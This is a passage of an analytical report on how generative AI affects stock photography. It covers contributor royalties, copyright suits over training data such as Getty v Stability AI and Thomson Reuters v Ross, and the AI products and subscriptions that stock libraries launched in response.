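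A photographer with 10,000 images and royalties of only $300 a year could, in theory, lose every sale and still gain from a $400 Adobe bonus. The actual bonus would be less than $400 because it depends partly on licences.

Sergeeva's two training payments in 2025 came to $292.05. If her royalties halved from July to December, the payments covered the loss only if she had been earning less than about $97 a month before. She calls stock her primary professional income, so she was presumably earning more than that.

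These comparisons use the total fall in royalties, but generators caused only part of it. Training payments would offset a larger share of that part alone. Nobody has measured how much of an individual contributor's loss was due to generators.

### Where contributors live and who depends on the income

Shutterstock has broken down contributors' earnings by region more than once, including in its report on reaching $1 billion in total payments. *Shutterstock pays out more than $80 million to contributors* (Struck, 2015) showed that the company paid contributors $83 million in 2014, about a third more than in 2013. Contributors in Europe received $59 million, those in Asia $12 million and those in the Americas just over $10 million. Those in Africa and Oceania together received about 2% of the total. Shutterstock's customers and contributors have changed a great deal since then, so these shares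 may no longer hold.

The people who wrote to the CMA included residents of Turkey, Poland, Portugal, Italy, Canada and Britain, but there were too few of them to compare countries. The percentages Shutterstock pays don't depend on where a contributor lives, so $200 a month may be a minor sum in one country and a large part of the rent in another.

The companies also don't publish how many contributors work full-time, but Getty's totals suggest that few live on this income. In 2024 Getty had about 576,000 creators and paid nearly $220 million in royalties, an average of about $380 each for the year. Some of that went to partner companies, so the average for individuals was lower.

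A small group of contributors depends on the money. Contributor G lived on footage sales for many years. Contributor I earned $700,000 over 16 years, or about $44,000 a year before expenses, not counting Getty royalties. Lavigne described his work as a meaningful commercial operation, but it averages only about 10,000 Canadian dollars a year. A 50% fall in earnings could put someone like Contributor I out of business, while the typical occasional seller would lose a few dollars.

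### Royalties that libraries still owe

Shutterstock's balance sheet shows that it owed contributors $98.3 million in royalties at the end of June 2026. That is the unpaid balance on that date, not a year's royalties. It is more than a full quarter's royalties, because Shutterstock's total cost of revenue for the quarter, which includes royalties and other expenses, was $93.8 million.

Shutterstock's debt to its contributors grew from about $29 million at the end of 2021 to $94 million at the end of 2025, according to figures compiled from the company's filings. Paid downloads fell over 2025, so ordinary royalties don't explain that year's increase. Part of it may be money from AI training that the contributor fund has collected but not yet paid out. Small balances could also have built up in the accounts of people who rarely sell, since $98.3 million is only about $49 for each of two million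 contributors. Shutterstock also took on contributors when it bought Pond5 and Envato. The balance sheet doesn't separate these sums.

Getty Images filed for bankruptcy on 21 October 2026, which gave its contributors a more urgent reason to ask about unpaid royalties. According to Schrader (2026), in *Getty Images files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware*, Getty emailed them that morning to say that their agreements, royalty rates and terms would stay the same, that they could expect that month's royalties by 30 October, and that they didn't need to do anything. They would also get a legal notice from Kroll, the firm handling notices in the case.

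Payment in full is more than holders of Getty's unsecured notes can expect, since they would recover an estimated 63% of their principal. But the email doesn't protect contributors from later royalty cuts. iStock's standard contract ties royalties to a rate card on Getty's website, and Getty has cut iStock's rates before. In 2011, five years after buying the site, it replaced royalty rates based on lifetime sales with rates that reset every January.

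## Copyright suits over stock photos used in training

How much a stock library can charge for training data depends partly on what happens to developers that use pictures without paying. In early 2023, Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion image generator, first in England and then in the United States. The English case went to trial, but Getty dropped its claim over training, so the court never decided whether training on Getty's photos was lawful.

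### Four separate questions

A photo of a nurse can lead to four different legal claims against the developer of an image generator, and a court can accept one while rejecting the others.

Training a model on a photo involves copying it. The developer downloads the photo, stores it, and loads temporary copies into the memory of the training chips. Copyright owners can normally forbid copying, so the dispute is about whether an exception allows it. That depends on the law of the country where the copying happens.

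The finished model may also be a copy of the photos. A model is a file of numbers, called weights, that the developer adjusts during training. If that file counts as a copy, people who import or distribute it may be infringing copyright, even in a country where the model wasn't trained.

The copyright question is narrower for a model's outputs than for its training. Copyright protects a particular photo of a nurse beside a window, but not the idea of that scene. A generated picture of the scene infringes only if it reproduces a substantial part of someone's photo, so it can take a sale from a photographer without infringing copyright.

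Early releases of Stable Diffusion sometimes drew a version of the Getty Images or iStock watermark across a new picture. Watermarks fall under trade mark law, so the main issue is whether people would think the picture was connected to Getty, not whether anyone copied a photo.

### Why Getty dropped most of its English case

Getty accused Stability of scraping millions of its pictures. In its letter of claim in January 2023, Getty said the training data contained 12 million links to its content. Stability had used datasets from LAION, a German non-profit that collects the web addresses and captions of online pictures. Thomas Barwick's company joined Getty in the case. Barwick, a photographer, supplies Getty exclusively and has about 35,000 photos and 15,000 videos on its sites.

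Stability AI admitted that it had trained on at least some of Getty's copyright works. In June 2022, two months before the public release of Stable Diffusion, its staff discussed removing watermarks from the data and predicted "a ton of noise" whether or not the training turned out to be legal. Their messages appear in the judgment of the High Court of England and Wales in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, which Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave on 4 November 2025 after a 12-day trial that June.

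By then Getty had abandoned the claim over training. UK copyright law covers copying in the UK, and Getty accepted that it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model there. Stability is an English company, but it trained the model on rented Amazon computers abroad. The location mattered because, as the law firm Sidley (2025) noted, English law has no equivalent of the American fair use defence. British law lets people copy works to analyse them by computer, but only for non-commercial research, so a company that trained a commercial generator on scraped photos in Britain would have had a weak defence.

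Getty gave up its claim over outputs for a different reason. Stability had blocked the prompts that Getty used to produce its examples, so Getty already had most of what it could have won from the judge. Blocking prompts is an easy way for a developer to end such a claim, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) described it as an established technique. But it doesn't change the model, and a developer can't easily block prompts for people who run a downloaded copy on their own computers. Getty's claim over copying from its database depended on these two claims, so it ended too.

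Getty pursued these claims until closing speeches, then abandoned them. In a December ruling, also called *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the judge formally dismissed them. She insisted that the order record how they had ended, so that nobody in Britain or elsewhere could later suggest that the court had ruled on them. Getty was still suing Stability in the US over the same training.

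### Whether the model is a copy

Getty's remaining copyright claim rested on the argument that the trained model was itself an infringing copy. British law forbids importing or distributing an "article" that one knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. An article made abroad can count as one if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this test because Stability had copied Getty's photos to make it, which would have been unlawful in Britain.

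The law firm Lewis Silkin thought a win for Getty could have made every generator trained on unlicensed work infringing whenever someone in Britain downloaded it.

Stability argued that an article had to be a physical object. The judge sided with Getty on this point, because people now store copies in the cloud and Parliament had meant to protect electronic copies however they are kept.

Getty lost this claim because the judge found that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy". Getty did not claim that the model contained any of its photos, only that Stability had copied photos while making it. The judge held that an infringing copy must contain a copy at some point, however briefly, and that Stable Diffusion never had. She relied on a 2004 case about a memory chip that was an infringing copy only for the fraction of a second that it held copied data. The weights of Stable Diffusion's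 first versions take up 3.44 gigabytes, while the LAION-5B dataset takes up about 220 terabytes, roughly 64,000 times as much.

Getty also argued that developers could escape British copyright law by copying photos abroad and importing the trained model. For photographers, this is a real weakness in the law, since a developer can choose where to rent its computers. But the judge held that Parliament can't have meant the import rules to cover something that isn't a copy.

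Experts for both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion, despite its file size, can produce pictures almost identical to ones in its training data, an effect called memorisation. The main cause is probably that the same picture appears many times in the data. That should worry stock photographers, because a bestselling picture may appear on hundreds of customers' websites. However, the judge saw no evidence that the model had memorised any of the works in Getty's claim.

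### The appeal

In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which she described as a new and important point that reasonable lawyers could disagree about. The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Judgments in such cases often take weeks or months, so the result may not come until 2027.

The law firm Mills & Reeve expects two main questions on appeal: whether an infringing copy has to be an actual copy, and whether the judge was right that Stable Diffusion wasn't one. The second will be harder for Getty because it never claimed at trial that the model stored its pictures.

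If Getty wins on the law, the judge has already settled much of the rest in its favour. She found that people in Britain had downloaded Stable Diffusion, perhaps millions of times, and that this would count as importing it. She also found that Stability distributed several versions through Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and knew enough about the training data to be liable.

But a win for Getty would cover only models that people download. Stability also ran a website, DreamStudio, where users generated pictures on servers outside Britain. The judge found that this imported nothing, so it couldn't infringe under these rules. Most designers use generators through a website or design software. A win would therefore hurt developers that give their models away more than those that sell access to them from foreign servers. It also wouldn't decide whether training in Britain needs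 permission. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* is mainly about the limits of the appeal.

Stock libraries also have difficulty in court because contributors usually keep their copyright. A library can generally sue over a contributor's photo only if it holds an exclusive licence. The judge found that seven of 14 sample contracts between Getty and its contributors were not exclusive in the legal sense. Two other photos were excluded because Getty couldn't prove it owned them. Shutterstock, whose contributors are free to sell the same files elsewhere, would presumably find it even harder to sue.

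### The watermarks

Getty won only a very small part of its trade mark claim. The judge found that early versions of Stable Diffusion, which users accessed through Stability's own services, had put iStock watermarks on pictures, and that a later version had put a Getty Images watermark on a picture of a Japanese temple garden.

| Claim | iStock watermark | Getty Images watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Identical mark on identical goods | Infringed, version 1 | Not infringed |
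| Similar mark, likely to confuse | Infringed, version 1 | Infringed, version 2 |
| Harm to the brand, or unfair advantage from it | Rejected | Rejected |

The judge called her findings against Stability "both historic and extremely limited in scope." They rested on a few example pictures, and she couldn't tell how often British users had produced similar ones. There was no evidence that any British user had got a watermark from the newer versions of Stable Diffusion. She refused extra damages and later refused Stability permission to appeal. By December 2025 Stability had retired all the versions concerned.

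The watermarks were more useful as evidence that Stability had trained on previews from Getty's websites, because a generator can't draw the Getty logo without having been trained on images that contain it. Developers have since become better at removing watermarks, and photographers whose pictures carry none don't have this evidence.

### German rulings on a stock photo and song lyrics

European Union law has exceptions for text and data mining, which means copying works so that a computer can look for patterns in them. Research organisations may do this for scientific purposes, and copyright owners can't opt out. Anyone else, including companies, may do it too unless the owner has reserved the right. For material online, the reservation has to be machine-readable so that a scraper can detect it.

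Robert Kneschke, the photo producer who counted Adobe Stock's generated images, tested these rules by suing LAION. LAION had downloaded each picture to check that it matched its caption, including one of his photos from a stock library's website. The library's terms prohibited automated downloading. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the research exception, because LAION had built the dataset for research and released it for free. The court held that the exception applied even though companies had later trained commercial models on the dataset.

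Kneschke lost again on appeal in December 2025. The higher court in Hamburg also accepted the general exception, since it wasn't satisfied that software in 2021 could have interpreted a prohibition written in ordinary language. A library can put its reservation in a form that software can read, but this only helps against new scraping, not with pictures already in a dataset. The rulings covered only the copying needed to build the dataset and didn't decide whether a company may train a generator on it.

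A week after the High Court's judgment, a Munich court took a different view of models. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics. The court held that OpenAI's language models had memorised the lyrics and so contained copies of them, and that the text and data mining exception didn't cover this copying.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Simple prompts had reproduced the lyrics almost word for word, so GEMA had evidence that the model contained them in some form. Getty had no such evidence for its photos and didn't argue that the model contained them. A photographer who could get a generator to reproduce one of his pictures on request would have a much stronger case in Munich than Getty had in London. Mills & Reeve pointed out that the Munich ruling doesn't bind British courts but might interest them on appeal.

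European judges may also hold developers responsible for what their models produce. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when answers from its Gemini chatbot infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The case is about news articles. The court often follows its advisers but doesn't have to.

### American rulings on fair use

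US law has no specific exception for data mining. A developer that copies without permission relies on fair use, a flexible defence in which judges weigh four factors:

- the purpose of the copying, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose
- how creative the original work is
- how much of it the defendant used
- the effect on the market for the original

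An appeals court first applied these factors to AI training in September 2026, in a case about legal research. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court decisions with short summaries, called headnotes, that its editors write. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer legal questions with passages from those decisions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, using thousands of the headnotes to frame the questions. The finished search engine showed users only the judges' words, which are not under copyright.

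Ross lost to Thomson Reuters in a Delaware federal court in February 2025. Of the four fair use factors, the judge found that purpose and market effect favoured Thomson Reuters and the other two favoured Ross, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. In 2023 he had declined to decide fair use before trial, but he later changed his mind. On appeal, Ross called its use "spectacularly transformative", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025). Law professors including Rebecca Tushnet and Pamela Samuelson filed a brief supporting Ross. The brief argues that training is fair use, according to Tushnet's summary in *A couple of Third Circuit amicus briefs* (2025).

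In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit appeals court upheld the ruling over 2,243 headnotes, treating the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Thomson Reuters's and had set out to compete directly with it. Ross advertised itself against Westlaw, and some law firms switched to it.

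Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, responded to the decision with *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance, which favours broad access to published work, objected in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court had misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express the idea. The objection has some force for a headnote that restates a judge's sentence, but little for a photograph, since two photographers in the same hospital ward will take different pictures.

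It is unclear how far the decision applies to image generators. The court pointed out that Ross's system wasn't generative, but copyright lawyers expected parties in other AI cases to test its reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A stock library could argue that its case is stronger than Thomson Reuters' because photos are more creative than headnotes and AI companies sell generated pictures to the same designers. Stability could answer that Ross used research material to build a rival research service, whereas an image generator makes new pictures and many of its users never bought stock photos.

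Two earlier rulings on generative AI, both issued by federal judges in San Francisco in June 2025, largely favored the developers. Authors had brought both cases over the use of their books. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training of its Claude models was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market, but added that training without permission would be unlawful in many cases.

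| Ruling | Material | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, 2024 and 2025 | One stock photo | LAION could copy it to build a dataset |
| San Francisco, June 2025 | Books | Anthropic's training was fair use, but its pirated library wasn't |
| San Francisco, June 2025 | Books | Meta's training was fair use on the evidence given |
| London, November 2025 | Stock photos | Stable Diffusion wasn't an infringing copy |
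| Munich, November 2025 | Song lyrics | OpenAI's models contained copies |
| Third Circuit, September 2026 | Legal headnotes | Ross's training wasn't fair use |

None of the three American rulings on fair use concerned pictures. In August 2024, a California judge allowed the main copyright claims to go ahead in a class action by illustrators against Stability, Midjourney and others. He decided only that the claims were plausible, including the theory that the model contains copies of the illustrators' work. Evox, a car photography company, has sued Stability, Runway and the art site DeviantArt over at least 100,000 photos, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

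### Market harm and the circularity objection

Stock libraries care most about the market factor in fair use, because they have sold training licences. A developer that scraped similar pictures arguably took something others were paying for.

The objection is that this argument is circular. Suppose a developer scraped a library's pictures instead of paying $30 million for a training licence. The library has lost that money only if training needs permission, because a developer whose use was fair never owed it. The judge would have to decide whether the training was fair before counting the loss, and so could not use the loss to decide that question. Otherwise any copyright owner could defeat a fair use defence by offering to sell a licence for the use in question.

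American courts usually count lost licence fees only in markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. A federal appeals court in New York set out this test in 1994, when it counted lost fees against the oil company Texaco, whose researchers had photocopied journal articles, because publishers had already set up a workable way to pay for copies. By this test, a library that sells training licences to several large companies has a stronger claim than a photographer who says only that he would have charged.

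Thomson Reuters made a similar argument against Ross. After Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, Ross paid a contractor for training material, and Thomson Reuters offered this as evidence of a market. Ross answered that it was the only company that had ever used headnotes for AI, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. The Delaware judge counted both the potential market for training data and the direct threat to Westlaw in Thomson Reuters' favour, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. Stock libraries have better evidence of a market than Thomson Reuters did, since Shutterstock, Getty and Freepik had all sold pictures for training by 2024.

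The deals don't fully answer the objection, though. Part of the fee pays for better files than a scraper can get, and developers would pay something for those even if training were plainly legal. Scrapers avoid paying for permission, and the price of permission depends on the legal question before the court. Some early buyers may also have paid to avoid lawsuits.

The timing helps the libraries a little, because Shutterstock launched its training datasets in July 2021, more than a year before Stable Diffusion came out and Getty sued. The product therefore existed before the current lawsuits could have scared anyone into buying it.

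Developers could cite the recent fall in Shutterstock's training revenue as evidence of a weak market with few buyers, while stock libraries could argue that the market is weak because developers can scrape without paying.

Chhabria, the judge in the Meta case, rejected the argument about lost training fees as circular but suggested another kind of harm. Copying books to train a model could let users flood the market with competing books, reducing sales of the originals. He thought this would often be the strongest argument against fair use, but the writers suing Meta had barely raised it. Alsup disagreed, comparing the argument to a complaint that teaching children to write well would produce more competing books.

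Stock photography may have the best evidence of any creative business that generated work is flooding its market. Shutterstock's paid downloads have dropped, and sales of pictures made without AI fell at the marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied. But those losses are evidence of harm from generated pictures in general, not from one developer's copying. A picture from Firefly, which Adobe trained mainly on its own library, can replace a stock photo as well as one from Stable Diffusion can. If a licensed generator would have done the same damage, Stability can argue that its copying didn't cause it. A library might reply that Stability couldn't have built its generator so cheaply or so early without scraping. That is plausible, but it would be hard to prove how much money the library lost as a result.

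### Getty's American case and the cost of suing

Getty filed its first US suit against Stability in Delaware in February 2023. The two companies spent much of the next two years arguing over whether that court had jurisdiction over Stability's English business. In August 2025 Getty withdrew the suit and filed a new one in federal court in San Francisco.

The move from Delaware to San Francisco had a disadvantage that nobody could have known at the time. Delaware is in the Third Circuit, so a judge there would now have to follow the Ross decision. A judge in San Francisco can consider it but doesn't have to follow it. The two rulings that favoured Anthropic and Meta came from the San Francisco court, but they don't bind its other judges either.

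Getty's defeat in London does little direct damage to its case in California. The English judge noted that Getty might be able to sue over training wherever it had taken place, and her order made clear that she hadn't ruled on the claims Getty abandoned. According to the law firm Travers Smith, Getty said it would use her findings of fact in the American case, including that its pictures were used in training. Tobitt (2025), in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*, confirmed that the American case was continuing after the London judgment.

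Getty's bankruptcy in October 2026 doesn't automatically stop its case against Stability. Under US law, a Chapter 11 filing halts most lawsuits against a company, but not the ones the company brings itself. The claim might bring in money for creditors, but Getty now has to justify its legal bills to them, which gives it a reason to settle.

Those bills are large. The English judge wrote that Getty had pursued its abandoned claims "at vast expense". In a statement quoted by BusinessCloud, Getty said it had spent millions of pounds against "only one provider" and called for rules that would force developers to disclose their training data. Getty has a point about disclosure, since it had to go through a trial before conceding that it couldn't prove where the training happened. Stability's general counsel, Christian Dowell, said the ruling had resolved the copyright concerns at the core of the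 case, according to Not Ltd's *AI firm Stability AI wins High Court case against Getty Images*. He overstated the ruling, because the core concern was the training, on which the judge didn't rule.

A single photographer could not afford a case like Getty's. A licence for 10,000 photos would have brought in only $1,250 at 12.5 cents each, one of the higher prices that Shutterstock's early deals imply. US law allows awards starting at $750 for each infringed work, or $75,000 for 100 photos, but generally only if the owner registered the work with the Copyright Office before the infringement began. A photographer with 10,000 unregistered photos would have to prove an actual loss.

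Photographers can share the cost of a lawsuit by suing as a group. Authors sued Anthropic this way, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, for pirated copies that Judge William Alsup had ruled weren't fair use. Most of the scraped stock photos came from public web pages, not pirate libraries, so photographers would first have to convince a court that training itself isn't fair use, an argument those authors lost.

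## What the libraries began to sell instead

Getty launched its own image generator in September 2023, while it was suing Stability AI for training one on Getty's photos. Over the next three years the libraries also introduced AI editing tools, unlimited subscriptions and paid services for AI developers. These products haven't made up for the stock sales that Shutterstock lost, and Getty doesn't publish sales figures for its generator.

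### Generators trained on licensed pictures

A customer types a description into Getty's generator and gets four candidate pictures. Getty Images (2023) announced that it had trained the model only on its own creative library, using technology from Nvidia. Getty also promised to keep generated pictures out of its libraries, so if a hospital generated a picture of a nurse for its brochure, a rival hospital couldn't license the same picture. But the US Copyright Office won't register a picture made from a prompt alone, so the first hospital might have no copyright claim if its rival copied the picture from the brochure.

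iStock got its own version in January 2024. According to Maginative's *Getty and NVIDIA Launch Generative AI by iStock*, $14.99 bought 100 prompts with four pictures each, or about 3.7 cents a picture. By 2025 iStock was charging $14.99 a month for unlimited generation, subject to a daily limit. That August, Getty also added its AI tools to iStock's image subscriptions, according to MarketBeat's *Getty Images Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. Within two years, a product that iStock had sold by the prompt had become an extra for subscribers.

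AI editing suits a stock library better than generating images from scratch, which brings in no licence fee for a photo. Getty Images' *Unlock endless possibilities for ideation & content creation* describes a tool that lets a designer replace part of a Getty photo by highlighting it and describing the change, or extend the background to fit a wide banner. The designer has to license the original photo to download the result, so the tool helps Getty sell stock pictures as well as AI.

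Both of Getty's generators depended on Edify, a family of Nvidia models. According to an editor's note on Nvidia's *Picture This*, Nvidia stopped offering a public preview of Edify in June 2025, although iStock still named it as the technology behind its generator that year. Getty has since upgraded its model, and it now describes the training data as licensed pictures "including" its own library.

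Adobe released Firefly in March 2023, six months before Getty launched its own generator. It trained the first version on Adobe Stock, openly licensed work and material whose copyright had expired. Adobe then put Firefly inside Photoshop, so a designer can add a nurse to a photo of an empty corridor without opening another program. The training data was less clean than the marketing implied, because Adobe Stock already contained AI-generated pictures. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that these made up about 5% of the images used to train Firefly, including some from Midjourney.

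Adobe said in September 2025 that its new AI products were bringing in more than $250 million a year, but that total includes an assistant for PDF documents. It also leaves out revenue from people who pay for Photoshop partly because Firefly is in it.

### Indemnity as a product

Getty extended its indemnity to generated pictures, whereas someone who runs Stable Diffusion on a home computer has to cover any legal costs themselves.

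| Generator | Training data | Legal cover per generated picture |
|---|---|---|
| Getty, at launch in 2023 | Getty's creative library | No limit |
| Getty, by 2026 | Licensed pictures, including Getty's | From $50,000; no limit on enterprise plans |
| iStock, 2025 | Getty's creative library | $10,000 |
| Shutterstock, June 2026 | Various, depending on the model | Backed by human review; no amount announced |

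US courts can award up to $30,000 per work for ordinary copyright infringement and up to $150,000 if it was deliberate. Getty's $50,000 cover would be enough for the ordinary maximum, but iStock's $10,000 would not, and legal fees could exceed either. A new picture of a nurse rarely reproduces a substantial part of anyone's photo, so most buyers will never need the cover and offering it costs Getty little.

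Indemnity didn't set the libraries apart for long. Microsoft promised in September 2023 to defend business customers of its AI tools against copyright claims, and Google and OpenAI made similar promises within two months. These promises covered only certain paid products, so a small business using a free chatbot wasn't covered, but a large company could get legal cover from the developers of the strongest models.

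Getty could still say that it had permission to use its training pictures, and most of the UK customers surveyed for the CMA cared about that permission. But Adobe also sells Firefly as trained on licensed material, so the training data can't explain most of Firefly's lead over Getty's tools among those customers. Most of that lead probably comes from Firefly being built into Photoshop.

### Unlimited downloads with AI included

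Shutterstock instead sold access to other companies' models. It had gained an unlimited subscription through Envato, and by late 2025 it had added image, video and audio generators to its unlimited products. It also introduced a video generator that uses models from Google, Runway and others, and can animate a customer's still photo. New users get two free generations.

On 11 June 2026 Shutterstock relaunched its whole library as a "human-led, AI-powered creative platform" (Shutterstock, 2026). Customers can search in ordinary sentences, edit stock photos in the browser, or generate something new. A feature called Model Match chooses a model to suit the prompt. Shutterstock also has an app inside ChatGPT. Contributors earn their usual royalty if a customer edits their picture with AI and then licenses it. BrianFagioli noted in *Shutterstock 'Evolves' Into 'Human-Led, AI-Powered Creative Platform'*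 that much of the platform's future seemed to be about generated and altered pictures, despite the emphasis on human creativity.

Six weeks later Shutterstock (2026) opened two unlimited plans to customers worldwide. The announcement did not include prices. Unlimited Images covers 83 million selected pictures, about a ninth of the 771 million that Melcher counted in the archive. Unlimited Plus covers more than 100 million files, including video, music and sound effects. Both plans include monthly credits for models from OpenAI, Google and Runway.

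On these plans, Shutterstock lets subscribers download stock files freely, within a fair-use policy, but limits how much they can generate. iStock does the reverse, selling unlimited generation and charging for the stock photo underneath an edit. The likely reason for the difference is cost, since Shutterstock presumably pays another company whenever a customer generates something, while another download of an existing photo costs it little beyond the royalty.

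Shutterstock's relaunch didn't stop the decline in its first full quarter. Content revenue and paid downloads both fell faster in July to September than in the quarter before, although unlimited plans should increase downloads. Subscriber numbers are a poorer test, because anyone who joined on 23 July hadn't yet paid for long enough to count in the September total. Shutterstock was also building the new platform on a smaller budget. It spent $17.6 million on product development in the second quarter of 2026, 15% less than a year earlier.

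### Services for AI developers

Shutterstock now also does work to order for companies that train models. Besides its archive, it offers them custom datasets, labelling and model evaluation.

In one common form of this work, a developer's model makes two pictures of a nurse from the same prompt and a reviewer picks the better one. After thousands of choices, the developer trains a second model to predict what reviewers prefer, then adjusts the generator to produce pictures that the second model rates highly. Reviewers can also compare a new version of the generator with the old one on the same prompts, to catch anything it does worse. Shutterstock sells both the preference data and this repeat testing.

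Reviewing the pictures that developers' models generate brings Shutterstock more reliable repeat business than selling an archive, because every new model needs fresh judgments. But it is probably much less profitable, because opinions about one developer's pictures are of little use to another and Shutterstock has to pay reviewers each time. Shutterstock also competes with specialist labelling companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI.

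Sales so far look small. Shutterstock reports them in the same revenue line as training licences, and the two together probably earned less than $8 million in the third quarter of 2026.

Getty has focused on putting its pictures into AI products. In The Motley Fool's *Getty Images (GETY) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Craig Peters named Google, OpenAI and Perplexity among the companies that build Getty's content into their services. Getty has also launched a server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI assistants search outside databases, so an assistant could look up a real photo instead of generating one.

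This income is uneven as well. Getty's "other" revenue was $15.7 million in the second quarter of 2025, when three new deals let it record a lot of revenue at once, and fell to $5.2 million a year later. Getty signed its OpenAI deal in the third quarter of 2025 and booked a large part of the value that year, but didn't announce it until 2026.

### iStock moves upmarket

Getty bought iStock to own the cheap end of the market. Twenty years later, Peters told investors that iStock would concentrate on its premium pictures and spend less on marketing that took too long to pay for itself. Exclusive premium content already brought in 70% of iStock's revenue.

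Peters gave two reasons for iStock's troubles. Search engines were sending fewer visitors as they added AI-generated answers, which reduced the number of new customers. Generative AI was also taking business across the cheap end of the market, mostly among customers who cared more about price than quality. He gave no visitor numbers, but his explanation is more direct evidence of lost search traffic than anything in Shutterstock's accounts.

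iStock had already stopped recruiting customers through free trials in June 2025. Getty's count of annual subscribers then fell by a quarter, to 240,000, and the company attributed this to the end of the trials and to weaker search traffic. Subscription Insider's *Getty Images Subscription Revenue Rises as Subscribers Fall* (2026) pointed out that Getty hadn't separated the two causes or published a retention rate for iStock. Without those figures, a deliberate retreat from unprofitable customers looks much the same as losing customers that Getty wanted to keep.

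The plan is reasonable if occasional buyers were going to leave anyway. But a library with fewer customers has less money to cover its fixed costs, and Peters warned that the change would hurt some of the company's measures into 2027. Getty is also opening its expensive brand to smaller buyers. In July Getty Images (2026) introduced single-user subscriptions for independent professionals who had used its pictures only for selected projects. Some of these professionals may be among iStock's better customers.

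### Owning the design tool

Adobe and Canva also sell the software in which many customers use stock pictures. If a designer generates a picture of a nurse instead of licensing one, Adobe loses a stock sale but still collects the Photoshop subscription. A Shutterstock customer who does the same has less reason to keep paying Shutterstock.

| Company | Design software | Generator | Evidence on stock sales |
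|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Photoshop and others | Firefly | Growing relative to Getty and Shutterstock, according to the CMA |
| Canva | Its own online editor | Its own and other companies' | Growing substantially, according to the CMA |
| Getty | None of comparable reach | Its own, first built with Nvidia | Creative revenue down 2.6%, April–June 2026 |
| Shutterstock | PicMonkey and an online editor | Other companies' models | Content revenue down 17%, April–June 2026 |

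Shutterstock owned the design tool PicMonkey and still lost sales faster than Getty, which had no comparable software. Owning a design tool seems to help only if customers already work in it every day. Few designers would leave Photoshop because a stock library had added an editor.

Getty held up for other reasons. According to Getty Images' *Form 8-K* (2026), editorial revenue rose 9.2% in the second quarter, helped by the World Cup. The company's total revenue fell because "other" revenue dropped, while creative and editorial sales together grew by about 2%.

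Creative revenue fell 2.6%, but it would have risen slightly without a shift towards editorial pictures among subscribers to Premium Access, Getty's subscription for large customers. Getty divides the income from Premium Access according to what subscribers download, and the shift took about 3.8 percentage points off creative growth. Getty attributed the shift to demand for event coverage, but it would also occur if subscribers had begun generating their own creative pictures. Getty filed for bankruptcy in October to cut more than $500 million of debt, according to *Getty Images files Chapter 11 to cut more than $500m of debt* (Rijo, 2026), so the filing is weak evidence about demand for its pictures.

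Freepik started as a library of free and cheap graphics and now sells a subscription that combines stock files, editing tools and other companies' AI models, similar to Shutterstock's new offer. If Freepik's sales grew while Shutterstock's shrank, that would suggest the bundle is sound and that Shutterstock executed it poorly or started too late. But Freepik is privately owned and doesn't publish quarterly figures as Shutterstock does, so the two are hard to compare.

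### Whether buyers pay more for human-made pictures

Getty and Shutterstock both advertise real pictures by real people. No library has published a clean test of whether this raises the price, which would require offering similar pictures with and without proof of human origin.

The cheap end of the market offers little evidence that buyers will pay extra for human work in general. Shutterstock and iStock sell almost only human-made pictures from their contributors, so they should have been able to raise prices if buyers wanted to pay more for such work. But Shutterstock's revenue per download stayed flat over the past year.

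Getty's expensive products did better. Premium Access revenue grew 5.5% in the second quarter of 2026, and revenue retention among its subscribers was nearly 100%, according to The Motley Fool's transcript. Those subscribers also get news and sport, exclusive pictures and strong legal protection, so they are paying for more than pictures made by people.

Custom content, which Getty produces for a particular client, grew by more than 350%. Getty didn't give an amount, so this could be a rise from $1 million to just over $4.5 million. These clients may care more about what a picture shows than how it was made. A hospital that commissions photos of its own nurses in its own wards gets pictures that a stock library or an image model can't supply.

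Proof of origin could matter more when someone other than the buyer demands it. Since June 2026, a New York law has required advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers, which gives them a reason to license photos of real models. Peters also claimed that consumer attitudes were slowing the use of AI in advertising, though he had a commercial interest in selling pictures.

Getty is adding C2PA records to its files. C2PA is a standard for attaching a signed history to a picture, listing, for example, the camera that took it and the software that changed it. Anyone with a compatible tool can check whether someone has altered the record. But many websites strip this data from uploads, and the record covers only how the file was made, so a staged photo of a model dressed as a nurse could still have a valid record.

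## The failed merger and Getty's bankruptcy

Getty's revenue reached a record $981.3 million in 2025, but the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In the months before the filing, it abandoned its merger with Shutterstock, lost two legal fights with investors and ran short of cash. Generated images were also taking some of its sales, but most of its 2026 losses had other causes.

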